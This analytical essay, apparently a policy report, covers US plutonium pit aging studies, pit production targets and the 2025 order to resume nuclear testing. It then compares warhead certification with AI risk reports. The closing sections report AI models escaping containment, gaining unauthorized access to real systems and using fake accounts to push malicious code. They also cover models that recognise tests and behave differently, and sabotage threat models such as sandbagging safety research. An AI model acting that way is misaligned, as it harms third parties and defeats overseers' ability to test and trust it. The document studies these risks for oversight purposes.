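In 2010 the directors of all three laboratories wrote to Representative Michael Turner, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee for nuclear forces, to dispute what many people had taken the study's summary to mean, that refurbishment would always be enough. The directors were Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos, Thomas Hunter of Sandia and George Miller of Livermore, who had argued for explosive tests in 1987.

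The weapons laboratory directors had a reasonable objection, since JASON's main finding was retrospective. They also knew the classified evidence better than anyone who had read only the summary. But their laboratories would design any replacement, and the public could not check their objections against the full report. The dispute is therefore hard to judge from outside, though nobody involved claimed that a deployed warhead had failed its yearly assessment.

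### What JASON's 2019 letter changed

In 2018, Congress asked for another review of plutonium aging. The request was too broad to complete in one summer, so JASON wrote a short letter in November 2019, which NNSA (2020) sent to the Senate the following April. NNSA and its supporters have relied on the letter ever since.

The letter did not shorten the 2006 lifetimes. Its unclassified part gives no lifetime at all, and states that current assessments "do not indicate any impending issues for the stockpile". Three other things were new:

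- Independently validated experiments had by then found changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium.
- JASON warned that the computer codes might be outside their valid range when scientists used them to assess old pits.
- It thought the laboratories had not given aging studies enough priority over the previous decade, and it urged the government to restore pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued.

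The advice to build was therefore based on uncertainty and the time needed to set up a factory, not on evidence that pits were about to fail. JASON estimated that, even if all went well, some pits in the stockpile would be eighty years old by the time the country had recreated the facilities and skills to make new ones.

NNSA also assumed that pit production would resume when it asked JASON what prudent steps could increase margins "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability". JASON suggested adjusting the boost gas, which crews had done or were already doing; cautiously modifying the explosive or other features; and keeping several types of warhead so that one aging problem would be less likely to affect them all. It warned that the second step might take warheads away from the designs that had passed explosive tests. JASON plainly endorsed new pits in its own words, but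 it had not been asked whether the country needed them.

### The 2026 study

NNSA responded to the new findings with a ten-year research plan in 2021. By then most pits in the stockpile were at least 30 years old, according to GAO. JASON reviewed the first five years of results in a study it completed in March 2026.

In July NNSA released the unclassified summary with all its text blacked out, citing an exemption that generally protects internal advice. This was a strange way to treat a summary written for the public, and it gave critics good reason to suspect that officials disliked the conclusion. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA released the text on 7 August but kept the full report secret.

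In JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the group reported "gradual changes" in the metal with age, at a level that did not call present weapons performance into question. Taken together, the public parts of the three studies look like this:

| | 2006 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present warheads | No near-term concern | No "impending issues" | Performance not in question |
| Minimum lifetime | Over 100 years for most types | No figure | No figure; new assessments due by fiscal year 2030 |
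| New pits | No recommendation | Restore manufacturing quickly | Establish a capability that "may be needed" |

JASON also wanted faster progress on Scorpius, the X-ray machine for subcritical experiments, whose delay had forced changes to the research plan. It called some statistical analyses of old data "difficult, and risky", particularly when scientists had collected the data for purposes other than studying aging, and asked for rigorous outside review before anyone used them for major decisions. This advice applies whether the results are alarming or reassuring.

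Both sides said the summary supported them. *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026) quoted Jay Coghlan of Nuclear Watch New Mexico as saying that "this plutonium aging excuse doesn't really hold water", and also noted that JASON had recommended continuing with plans to make pits. The summary best fits a middle position, since the evidence does not show a need to replace pits now, but JASON still thought it unwise to have no way of making them.

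### Targets and delays

The United States stopped making pits in quantity when Rocky Flats closed in 1989. Los Alamos made 31 for the W88 between 2007 and 2011. Congress then required at least 10 pits for the stockpile during 2024, 20 during 2025, 30 during 2026 and 80 during 2030 (U.S. Code, *Title 50*, 2024 edition). In 2018, NNSA adopted a plan to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina.

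In October 2024, Los Alamos finished the first such pit in more than a decade, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Explosive Cores for Nuclear Weapons Unnecessary, Scientists Say* (2025). A year later, The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had met the legal target, but a spokesman declined to answer, citing classification. The newspaper knew of only that one pit.

NNSA has responded by setting more ambitious goals. In a February 2026 memo, it told Los Alamos to reach 60 pits a year by the end of 2028 and to be capable of raising that to 100 (Liang, 2026, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos was expanding its capability so that it could make at least 100 pits in total by the same date (Williams, 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). He asked for $4.9 billion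 for pit production in fiscal year 2027. Savannah River is further behind. Liang reports a working cost estimate of $25 billion, which NNSA called a "budgetary placeholder", and a completion date between late 2031 and mid-2035, which some NNSA employees told GAO they doubted.

### Whether the country needs new pits

The best argument for starting pit production early is that replacing the stockpile of roughly 3,700 warheads would take decades. If factories made 80 pits a year from 2035, they would have produced 2,400 by 2065, when a pit made in 1980 would be 85 years old, and 3,600 by 2080, when it would be 100. At that rate, a government that waited for clear signs of trouble could not replace the stockpile in time.

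The result of this calculation depends heavily on the assumptions that every warhead stays in service, every old pit needs replacing, and pits reach the end of their lives at ages that the laboratories and JASON gave only as minimums. Officials could also keep some warheads in service by adding margin, or use younger pits from storage. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that some existing pits are suitable for reuse. In 2019, JASON accepted that reuse could solve certain problems, but noted that the plutonium would be just as old.

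New pits carry their own risk because a factory with new equipment, new staff and a modified process will make them slightly different from those made at Rocky Flats. The laboratories will have to judge whether the differences matter. Supporters of the replacement warhead warned about this gradual accumulation of changes, which now extends to the most important part of the primary.

*The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund 2026, in *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) accuses NNSA of cutting safety corners and avoiding financial oversight to fix a problem "that elite scientists say doesn't exist". The article is right that JASON's latest findings agree with its earlier ones and do not support rushing production because of aging. The quoted phrase goes too far, since JASON did report aging and advise the government to establish a production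 capability. That advice concerned future options, however, and set no target of 60 or 100 pits a year.

Aging is also only one of NNSA's reasons for making new pits, and lately not the one it stresses. When members of the public objected to an earlier expansion, NNSA replied that claims of no need for new pits were "not consistent with federal law", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production*. The legal requirement binds NNSA but does not show that Congress was right to impose it. In the part of his testimony about pits, Williams justified faster production by military requirements, jobs and the danger of relying on a single site, and did not mention aging. Elsewhere he cited Russia's new weapons and a forecast that China could have more than a thousand warheads by 2030, and said that NNSA would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific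 stewardship organization".

Much of the demand for pits comes from new warheads. The pit that Los Alamos finished in 2024 was for the W87-1, a new land-based missile warhead that NNSA expects to start producing in the early 2030s. The W93, for submarines, should follow in the mid-2030s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) reported that NNSA planned to eventually replace all 1,900 submarine missile warheads with new ones that use insensitive high explosive. It questioned how much safer this would be, because the missile's propellant sits right beside the warheads and is as easy to detonate as conventional high explosive.

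The two reasons call for different schedules. If the purpose is to insure against aging, NNSA could build a modest plant and decide how far to enlarge it when the new lifetime assessments arrive in 2030. If the purpose is to supply new warheads, the schedule depends on their delivery dates, regardless of any findings about old plutonium. Critics who cite JASON are therefore answering only part of NNSA's case, and officials cannot explain the hurry by citing aging. JASON's findings on plutonium cannot determine whether the country should have the W87-1 and the W93, which is a question of military policy.

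## The 2025 order to resume testing

The President learns from the annual letters whether a problem with a warhead requires an explosive test. On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced new tests, citing "other countries testing programs" rather than the condition of US warheads. He made the announcement in a social media post shortly before meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. He wrote that the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" and that the process would begin immediately (Breaking Defense's *US nuclear arsenal currently safe, reliable* (2025)).

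### What "testing" meant

The Pentagon tests only the missiles and aircraft that carry warheads, so it could not have carried out a nuclear explosion. NNSA, part of the Energy Department, tests the warheads themselves. "Testing" in the order could have meant several things, most of which the United States was already doing.

| Kind of test | Nuclear yield | Already under way in October 2025? |
|---|---|---|
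| Missile launches without live warheads | None | Yes, including three or four land-based missiles a year |
| Tests of warhead components | None | Yes, more than 1,000 a year |
| Subcritical experiments | None | Yes, 34 between 1992 and May 2024 |
| Explosive tests | Yes | No, none since 1992 |

Officials gave conflicting accounts of which kind of test Trump meant. The morning after the post, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) questioned Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to command STRATCOM. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, took the post to mean nuclear explosions. Correll said he "wouldn't presume" that it did. Senator Angus King suggested that Trump might have meant tests of delivery systems, since Russia had announced a test of a nuclear-powered cruise missile days earlier. Correll agreed that this was possible. According to Defense One (2025), Trump's own explanation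 was "We have test sites; it'll be announced."

Energy Secretary Chris Wright then told Fox News that the plan was for "systems tests" of the other parts of a weapon and "not nuclear explosions", as Defense Daily reported. If so, the order changed very little. But Lewis and Stein (2025) wrote in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that statements by the Vice President and the Defense Secretary had not cleared up the confusion, and Wright's explanation did not become settled policy. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told senators that the administration was still working out how to carry out the order. According to Navy Times, he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions.

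### The assessments before and after the order

The most recent full set of assessments had gone to the President in January 2025. Reed asked Correll whether anything learned since then suggested that the certification was no longer accurate. Correll did not mention any such information and said he expected the yearly process to continue.

The next set was already well advanced. Laura McGill, the director of Sandia, signed her first assessment letter on 22 September, five weeks before Trump's post, and said she was "absolutely confident in the stockpile". Sandia Lab News published the remark two weeks after the post, in *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025). The Foreign Service Journal (2026) gives 22 September as the completion date for the whole certification, but the STRATCOM commander and the two secretaries still had months to finish their parts.

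David Beck, the nominee to run NNSA's weapons programs, had told senators on 7 October that he knew of no technical reason for a test, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rosen grills NNSA defense programs nominee on nuclear weapons testing* (2025).

The secretaries' contribution was a harder test of the technical judgment, because they served the President who had just announced the opposite policy. On 26 March 2026 Correll, by then the commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that their departments had informed Congress in their latest joint letter that the country had "sufficient testing to satisfy ourselves" that its warheads were reliable and effective. Navy Times identifies this letter as the certification for 2025–2026, so the finding did not change after the order.

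Correll could have given a more independent view in his testimony. When Reed asked whether he saw a military need for tests, he replied that the Energy Department determines that need and aligned himself with its position. The law requires the commander to write a separate assessment, but Correll cited only the joint letter. He added that the country should make sure it has "thought through" how to resume tests in case it ever needs to.

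This was also an incomplete trial for the laboratories. They normally finish their technical work in the summer, so the directors had probably reached their conclusions before Trump wrote the order. The letters due by 1 December 2026 come from the first cycle to begin after it.

### The Energy Secretary's "other reasons"

Wright gave the clearest statement of the administration's position on 13 May 2026, in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (official transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy and National Nuclear Security*, 2026). Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked him to promise that the administration would not conduct an explosive test, and he answered that the decision belonged to the President. When she asked what he would advise, he said that the laboratory leaders and the STRATCOM commander had again certified the stockpile as reliable, but that "there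 may be other reasons" for a President to want a test.

Rosen pressed Wright for a yes or no. He said "there is not a need for explosive testing" to assure reliability. Her office titled its announcement of the exchange *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed* (Office of Senator Jacky Rosen, 2026). The title is broader than Wright's answer, which ruled out only reliability as a reason for a test.

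Rosen then turned to Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, who had told her at his confirmation hearing that he "would not advise testing". Before he could answer, the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, told him to give his opinion but not his recommendation. Williams supported Wright's statement on the technical question, but called testing "a multidimensional problem" with geopolitical and political aspects for the President to weigh. Rosen objected that she had asked about the science. Williams was more guarded than at his confirmation hearing, but Wicker's instruction makes it hard to tell whether he had changed his mind.

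### Would explosions verify old warheads?

Navy Times notes that some experts still believe only explosive tests can verify that aging warheads are safe and reliable. Their view has some basis, because nearly all the old tests of stockpile weapons used newly built units, so there is little direct evidence of how a 40-year-old warhead explodes. The W84's disappointing yield also showed that a test could reveal a problem nobody had predicted.

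But a few tests would verify much less than this argument suggests. The laboratories would need 29 successes in a row for each warhead type to show with 95 percent confidence that it works at least 90 percent of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

A failure would be much more informative than a success. If every warhead of a type had the same flaw, one explosion under the right conditions might expose it. Testing an old warhead would therefore have some scientific value, and the law allows directors to list tests that would be useful but are not necessary. The claim that *only* explosions can provide confidence goes much further and conflicts with the assessments of the people who have seen the classified evidence. Those people also run the program that replaced tests, so they have a stake in the question, but the laboratories would presumably get much of the work if tests resumed.

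### The policy arguments

Trump justified the order by citing what other countries were doing. The State Department has asserted in reports since 2019 that Russia has conducted nuclear weapons experiments with some yield, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2026 the administration also accused China of a secret test in June 2020. Both countries deny the allegations, and some outside experts dispute them. China called the accusation an attempt "to fabricate excuses for resuming" US tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (Singh, 2026). At his confirmation hearing, Correll had said that neither country had carried out an explosion "that we know of". His statement is hard to reconcile with the State Department's reports on Russia, unless he meant only larger tests.

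Even if the allegations are true, testing "on an equal basis" would do little to settle doubts about the reliability of old warheads. The Foreign Service Journal describes the alleged tests as having very low yields. JASON found in 1995 that tests that small would be a poor guide to a warhead's performance. Jill Hruby, a former head of both NNSA and Sandia, likewise believes that very small tests would add information that stewardship doesn't need.

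Supporters have offered several other reasons:

- **Bargaining power.** In 2020 some advocates thought a test could help the United States to negotiate a three-way arms deal with Russia and China.
- **Technical superiority.** A former Trump official argued in 2024 for tests of new weapons, to stay ahead of the combined Russian and Chinese stockpiles.
- **Resolve.** Senator Tom Cotton told Correll that weapons tests of all kinds can send "a strong message of resolve and deterrence".
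- **Effects on equipment.** Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, wants tests to find out how well modern technology would survive a nuclear attack (Bolt, 2026, in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again*).

Luckey's argument has a precedent, since the United States used to conduct effects tests, which often produced surprises. Any new effects tests would have to be underground, because a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

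The main argument against testing is that rivals would learn more than the United States. Siegfried Hecker, who as director of Los Alamos had wanted to carry out the last tests allowed in the 1990s, argued in November 2025 that a US test would free Russia and China to resume their own and catch up. The United States has conducted 1,054 tests, compared with Russia's 715 and China's 45, and has much better computers for interpreting the results. Ten more tests each would add about 1 percent to the US total and 22 percent to China's. Test counts are a crude measure of knowledge, but the difference is large. The experts interviewed in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) also expected other countries to follow.

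Russian President Vladimir Putin had said in October 2025 that Russia would "respond in kind" to tests by others. Reed also worried about Pakistan, India and North Korea.

Hecker's argument would be somewhat weaker if Russia and China were already testing in secret, because they would be learning something anyway. But a country has to keep its tests small to hide them, and it would learn far more from open tests at full yield. A test is also of limited value as a bargaining tool for this reason. The threat of one might persuade rivals to negotiate, but an actual test would give them license to test openly at full yield, which is what they stand to gain from most.

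### How quickly the United States could test

A full explosive test could not have started "immediately". Since 1993 the government's goal has been to be ready to test within 24 to 36 months of a President's decision. A 2022 memorandum from President Joe Biden set a minimum goal of being able to explode a weapon from the stockpile, with "limited diagnostics", within 36 months. ExchangeMonitor gives a time of six to ten months for a "simple test".

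Scientists need good instruments to understand how reliable an old warhead is. A quick test with few instruments would serve mainly as a demonstration, and if it failed, the laboratories might have too little data to work out why.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies concluded in 2012 that environmental, health and safety rules affected the schedule for resuming tests more than technical requirements or the need to restore facilities did. The 36-month figure depends on officials overcoming the legal obstacles. A President could shorten the wait by declaring a national emergency and waiving the relevant laws and regulations, but crews would still have to prepare the site, device and instruments.

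NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal year 2010. It relies on subcritical experiments and other work to keep people in practice, and in 2023 it planned to reach three subcritical experiments a year by the end of the decade. Some supporters of testing want greater readiness, including a former Trump official who has called for "immediate test readiness" so that a President could respond quickly to a rival.

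Counting from the date of Trump's post, the US could have carried out a simple test between late April and late August 2026, and could carry out a full one between October 2027 and October 2028. The lack of a full test by December 2026 therefore does not show that the administration has decided against one.

### The Nevada explosion of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off a large underground chemical explosion at the Nevada site to improve the detection of other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). In May, Williams had told senators that crews had dug a cavern in the P-Tunnel complex, were filling it with many tons of chemical explosive, and planned to surround it with sensors.

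The experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a country explodes a nuclear device inside a large cavity to muffle the shaking that would reveal it. Washington alleges that China did this in 2020 (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Unlike a subcritical experiment, this one provided no evidence about US warheads. It may help settle whether rivals are cheating, the factual dispute behind Trump's order.

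The administration was also looking for other ways to deal with its suspicions. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the administration was pressing China to agree to such visits.

### What the letters could and could not prevent

As of early December 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive testing. Outsiders have limited ways to track any preparations for a test. The chair of a federal safety board told Congress that summer that officials had denied the board unredacted reports and schedules of highly hazardous work at the Nevada site, as Neugeboren (2026) reported in an article on the board's limited access. The denial is a problem for safety oversight but not evidence that anyone is preparing a nuclear test.

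The letters did limit the reasons that officials could credibly give. Wright wanted to keep the President's options open, and raising doubts about old warheads would have been the easiest way, but he conceded that reliability did not require a test. Saying otherwise would have contradicted assessments that Congress receives unaltered and that Reed and Rosen both used to press witnesses. An administration that wants to test must now defend the decision as foreign or military policy.

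The letters did not limit the President's decision. The law requires each director to say whether a test is necessary, but it does not require a President to wait until one of them says it is. The 1992 ban appears to have lapsed, and the Senate never approved the test ban treaty. Two older treaties still require any test to be underground and no larger than 150 kilotons, which still allows a wide range of tests. Rosen and other senators have introduced a bill to stop a President from resuming tests unilaterally, and Congress could also refuse to fund them.

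The absence of a test also does not show that the letters prevented one, because the vague order, the long preparation time and the likely Russian response could each explain it. When the directors negotiated their safeguards in 1995, they were worried that a President might refuse a test they needed, and the safeguards did not cover a President who wanted an unnecessary test.

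## AI risk reports compared with warhead assessments

Some AI developers now publish documents that serve part of the purpose of the laboratory directors' letters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first, a pilot report, in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that autonomous actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

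Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under a policy that calls for a new one every three to six months. It covered all the company's models, including those only its staff can use. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

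### Anthropic's case

Anthropic worries that a model with powerful access inside an organization could tamper with the organization's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists eight ways this might happen, including deliberately poor work on safety research, hidden flaws in code that would help a future model, escape from the company's computers, and interference in government decisions. The analysis covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall.

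Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. For each, the expected harm is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, times the chance that nothing does. The company rates these factors in words, without numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stopped it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
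| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low, combined with the harm | See left | Low |

Much of the table depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the tests and monitoring that Anthropic uses to judge them. If that claim is right, not finding severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none.

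How much a clean test result lowers the chance of severe hidden misalignment depends on how often the tests would catch it. Suppose the chance is 10 percent before testing. If the tests would catch it nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If they would catch it half the time, the chance falls only to about 5 percent. If the model can always hide it, the chance stays at 10 percent.

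Anthropic rates severe misalignment across most situations as "very unlikely", but none of its four supporting arguments leads to that rating alone. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each lead to a rating of "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately misaligned models and its review of the training process each lead only to "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can make a strong case together if they are largely independent. But if models could hide misalignment, both the experience with earlier models and the alignment tests would mislead in the same way. The weapons laboratories had a similar problem when they combined uncertainties that came from the same computer code.

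The company acknowledges much of this. It lists as limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that their behavior might change suddenly as they grow. It also published Claude's own review of the risk assessment, a step that has no equivalent in warhead work.

### What METR saw

In October 2026 three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR did not change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

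The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in these ways, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

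This is a serious criticism even though the two sides agree on the rating. Good safeguards might still work on a stronger model, but an argument based on a model's weakness no longer holds once a stronger one replaces it. In 2002, the Foster panel similarly judged the warhead process adequate in the short run but not in the long run.

METR's judgment about capabilities is uncertain. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It thought the model was roughly in line with earlier trends and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That conclusion is plausible, but a laboratory that could not find a warhead's failure threshold could not calculate the warhead's margin.

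METR has several times criticized Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusion. In a review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but found some of the supporting claims weak. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. It found that this section of the February report, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, did not adequately support its conclusion.

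The reviewers had more information in November, when Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

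A reviewer who sees only the company's written case cannot easily tell when a safeguard is switched off. In February Anthropic listed classifiers, programs that block help with biological weapons, among the protections behind its rating for that risk. But from May 2025 to April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people could use those platforms. Outside vendors had vetted them, which reduces the danger, but the protection Anthropic described in February had a large gap at the time.

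### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is building its approach around safety cases. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The document covers technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

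OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It conceded they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behavior can emerge at each level of AI capability.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the changes made since. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, not counting the time a person or monitor takes to detect the problem.

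OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. These reviews are more like the certification of a new warhead than the annual assessment, because in both cases reviewers decide whether a design may move to a setting where a failure would matter more. But OpenAI has to start earlier, because a model in training can already act on other computers if it gets out, while a warhead design on a computer can't hurt anyone.

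The standard for passing is also less definite for AI models. A certified warhead must meet military characteristics that officials wrote down in advance, including numerical limits for accidents. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a highly capable model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what is sufficient. The company's top leadership, which also has a business interest in releasing the model, approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

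### The argument for a comparison

Neither weapons laboratories nor AI developers can run a test that produces the failure they fear most. Both have tests that cover part of the problem, some theory, and experience with similar systems. Experts must use their judgment to combine this evidence, and they usually work for an institution with a stake in the answer. If this description fits both fields, AI developers might learn from how the warhead judgments went wrong and from the checks Congress placed on those judgments.

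AI companies tend to choose other comparisons. OpenAI mentions aviation and nuclear power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, citing the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those industries are better models for regulation, because outsiders already oversee private companies there, but warheads are a closer match as a guide to evidence. Airlines fly every day and banks fail fairly often, so their regulators can learn from a steady supply of accidents, while there is no record of accidental nuclear detonations or AI catastrophes to study.

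The obstacle to a full test is somewhat different in each field. The United States could explode an old warhead if it had prepared a site, but it refrains as a matter of policy. An AI developer could not stage a real loss of control without risking a catastrophe. The failure might also be hard to see. In February Anthropic said it was prioritizing cases in which a model raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. A model could do that by spoiling some safety research, and people might not notice for years.

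### Past explosions and missing catastrophes

US weapons designers can compare a warhead with the results of 1,054 explosive tests, including some with far lower yields than they had predicted. AI developers have never seen a catastrophe of the kind they are trying to rule out. That record offers limited reassurance, because ten weeks of public use without a catastrophe would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of one is below about 26 percent a week.

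Weeks are a better measure of the record than conversations, because most conversations give a model no opportunity to do anything catastrophic. A popular model handles an enormous number of conversations each week, so treating each one as an independent trial would make the estimated risk tiny. Misalignment that appears only in rare, high-stakes situations could go undetected through millions of uneventful chats, much as the W80 warhead's weakness went undetected in every test that was not cold enough.

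AI developers have a growing record of smaller failures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

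The fourth incident shows how an approval can miss existing evidence. In its February report, which focused on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage very low. The incident had happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August because its first scan had missed a set of transcripts that it later assembled for METR. Anthropic found the evidence partly because outsiders were about to review it.

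The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a different incident in August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic had not yet reviewed the test transcripts when it published its August risk report.

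These incidents are the closest AI equivalent to the disappointing warhead tests. None was a catastrophe, and the testers had switched off safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. But the incidents showed that experts had misjudged a system they had already examined. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

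### Old designs and new models

The newest warhead in the US stockpile went into production in 1989. The laboratories have had decades to study each type, and each year they assess whether it has changed too much. Anthropic, by contrast, has to assess a new model in almost every risk report. Its pilot report covered the models of summer 2025, and its February report focused on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), issued in April for Claude Mythos Preview, described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August report covered Mythos 5 and Model 2 as they stood on 15 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after that date.

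A warhead assessment takes about 14 months. If an AI developer took that long to produce a risk report, the model would probably be obsolete before anyone signed the report.

Anthropic deals with this partly by arguing that its new models are similar to earlier ones. It trained them in much the same way, and the earlier models showed no severe misalignment across most situations. This argument is reasonable, and the weapons laboratories use it for every refurbished warhead, but it failed for the W84, whose yield fell after a series of changes that engineers had judged harmless. The changes between AI models are much larger, and developers make them to get different behavior, at least in what the new model can do.

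Theory helps weapons designers more than it helps AI developers. Physicists understand most of what happens in a nuclear explosion, though their codes still depend on some adjusted numbers. Nobody can yet predict from a model's internal workings how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched its training for the origin of some of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent". Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

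AI developers have a large advantage over the weapons laboratories because they can repeat an experiment many times, while the laboratories never ran a long series of identical explosive tests. AISI could give Mythos 5 the same kind of task 43 times, and the nine bad runs imply a true rate of bad runs of roughly 11 to 35 percent under those conditions. Developers can also change one feature of a test and run it again, or deliberately train a misaligned model to see whether their auditors catch it. AI would be much easier to certify than a warhead if a shortage of trials were the only problem.

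### Tests that a model can recognize

Unlike a plutonium pit, which ages the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, an AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

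Schoen and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that recognizing a test affects how a model behaves. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information from its users, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often reasoned that they were in a test, and the experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert behavior. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

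A similar dispute followed the AISI incident. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since biased reasoning has declined with its successive releases. But good behavior in a test fits both explanations, and a model that behaves well only because it detects the test may behave worse outside one.

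Weapons inspectors can make up for a small sample by taking a larger one, because each warhead they inspect has some chance of revealing a defect. But if a model always detects tests and behaves well when it does, more clean results from the same kind of test add no evidence. Anthropic has stress-tested its alignment assessment and believes it is robust to evaluation awareness, but acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it thinks.

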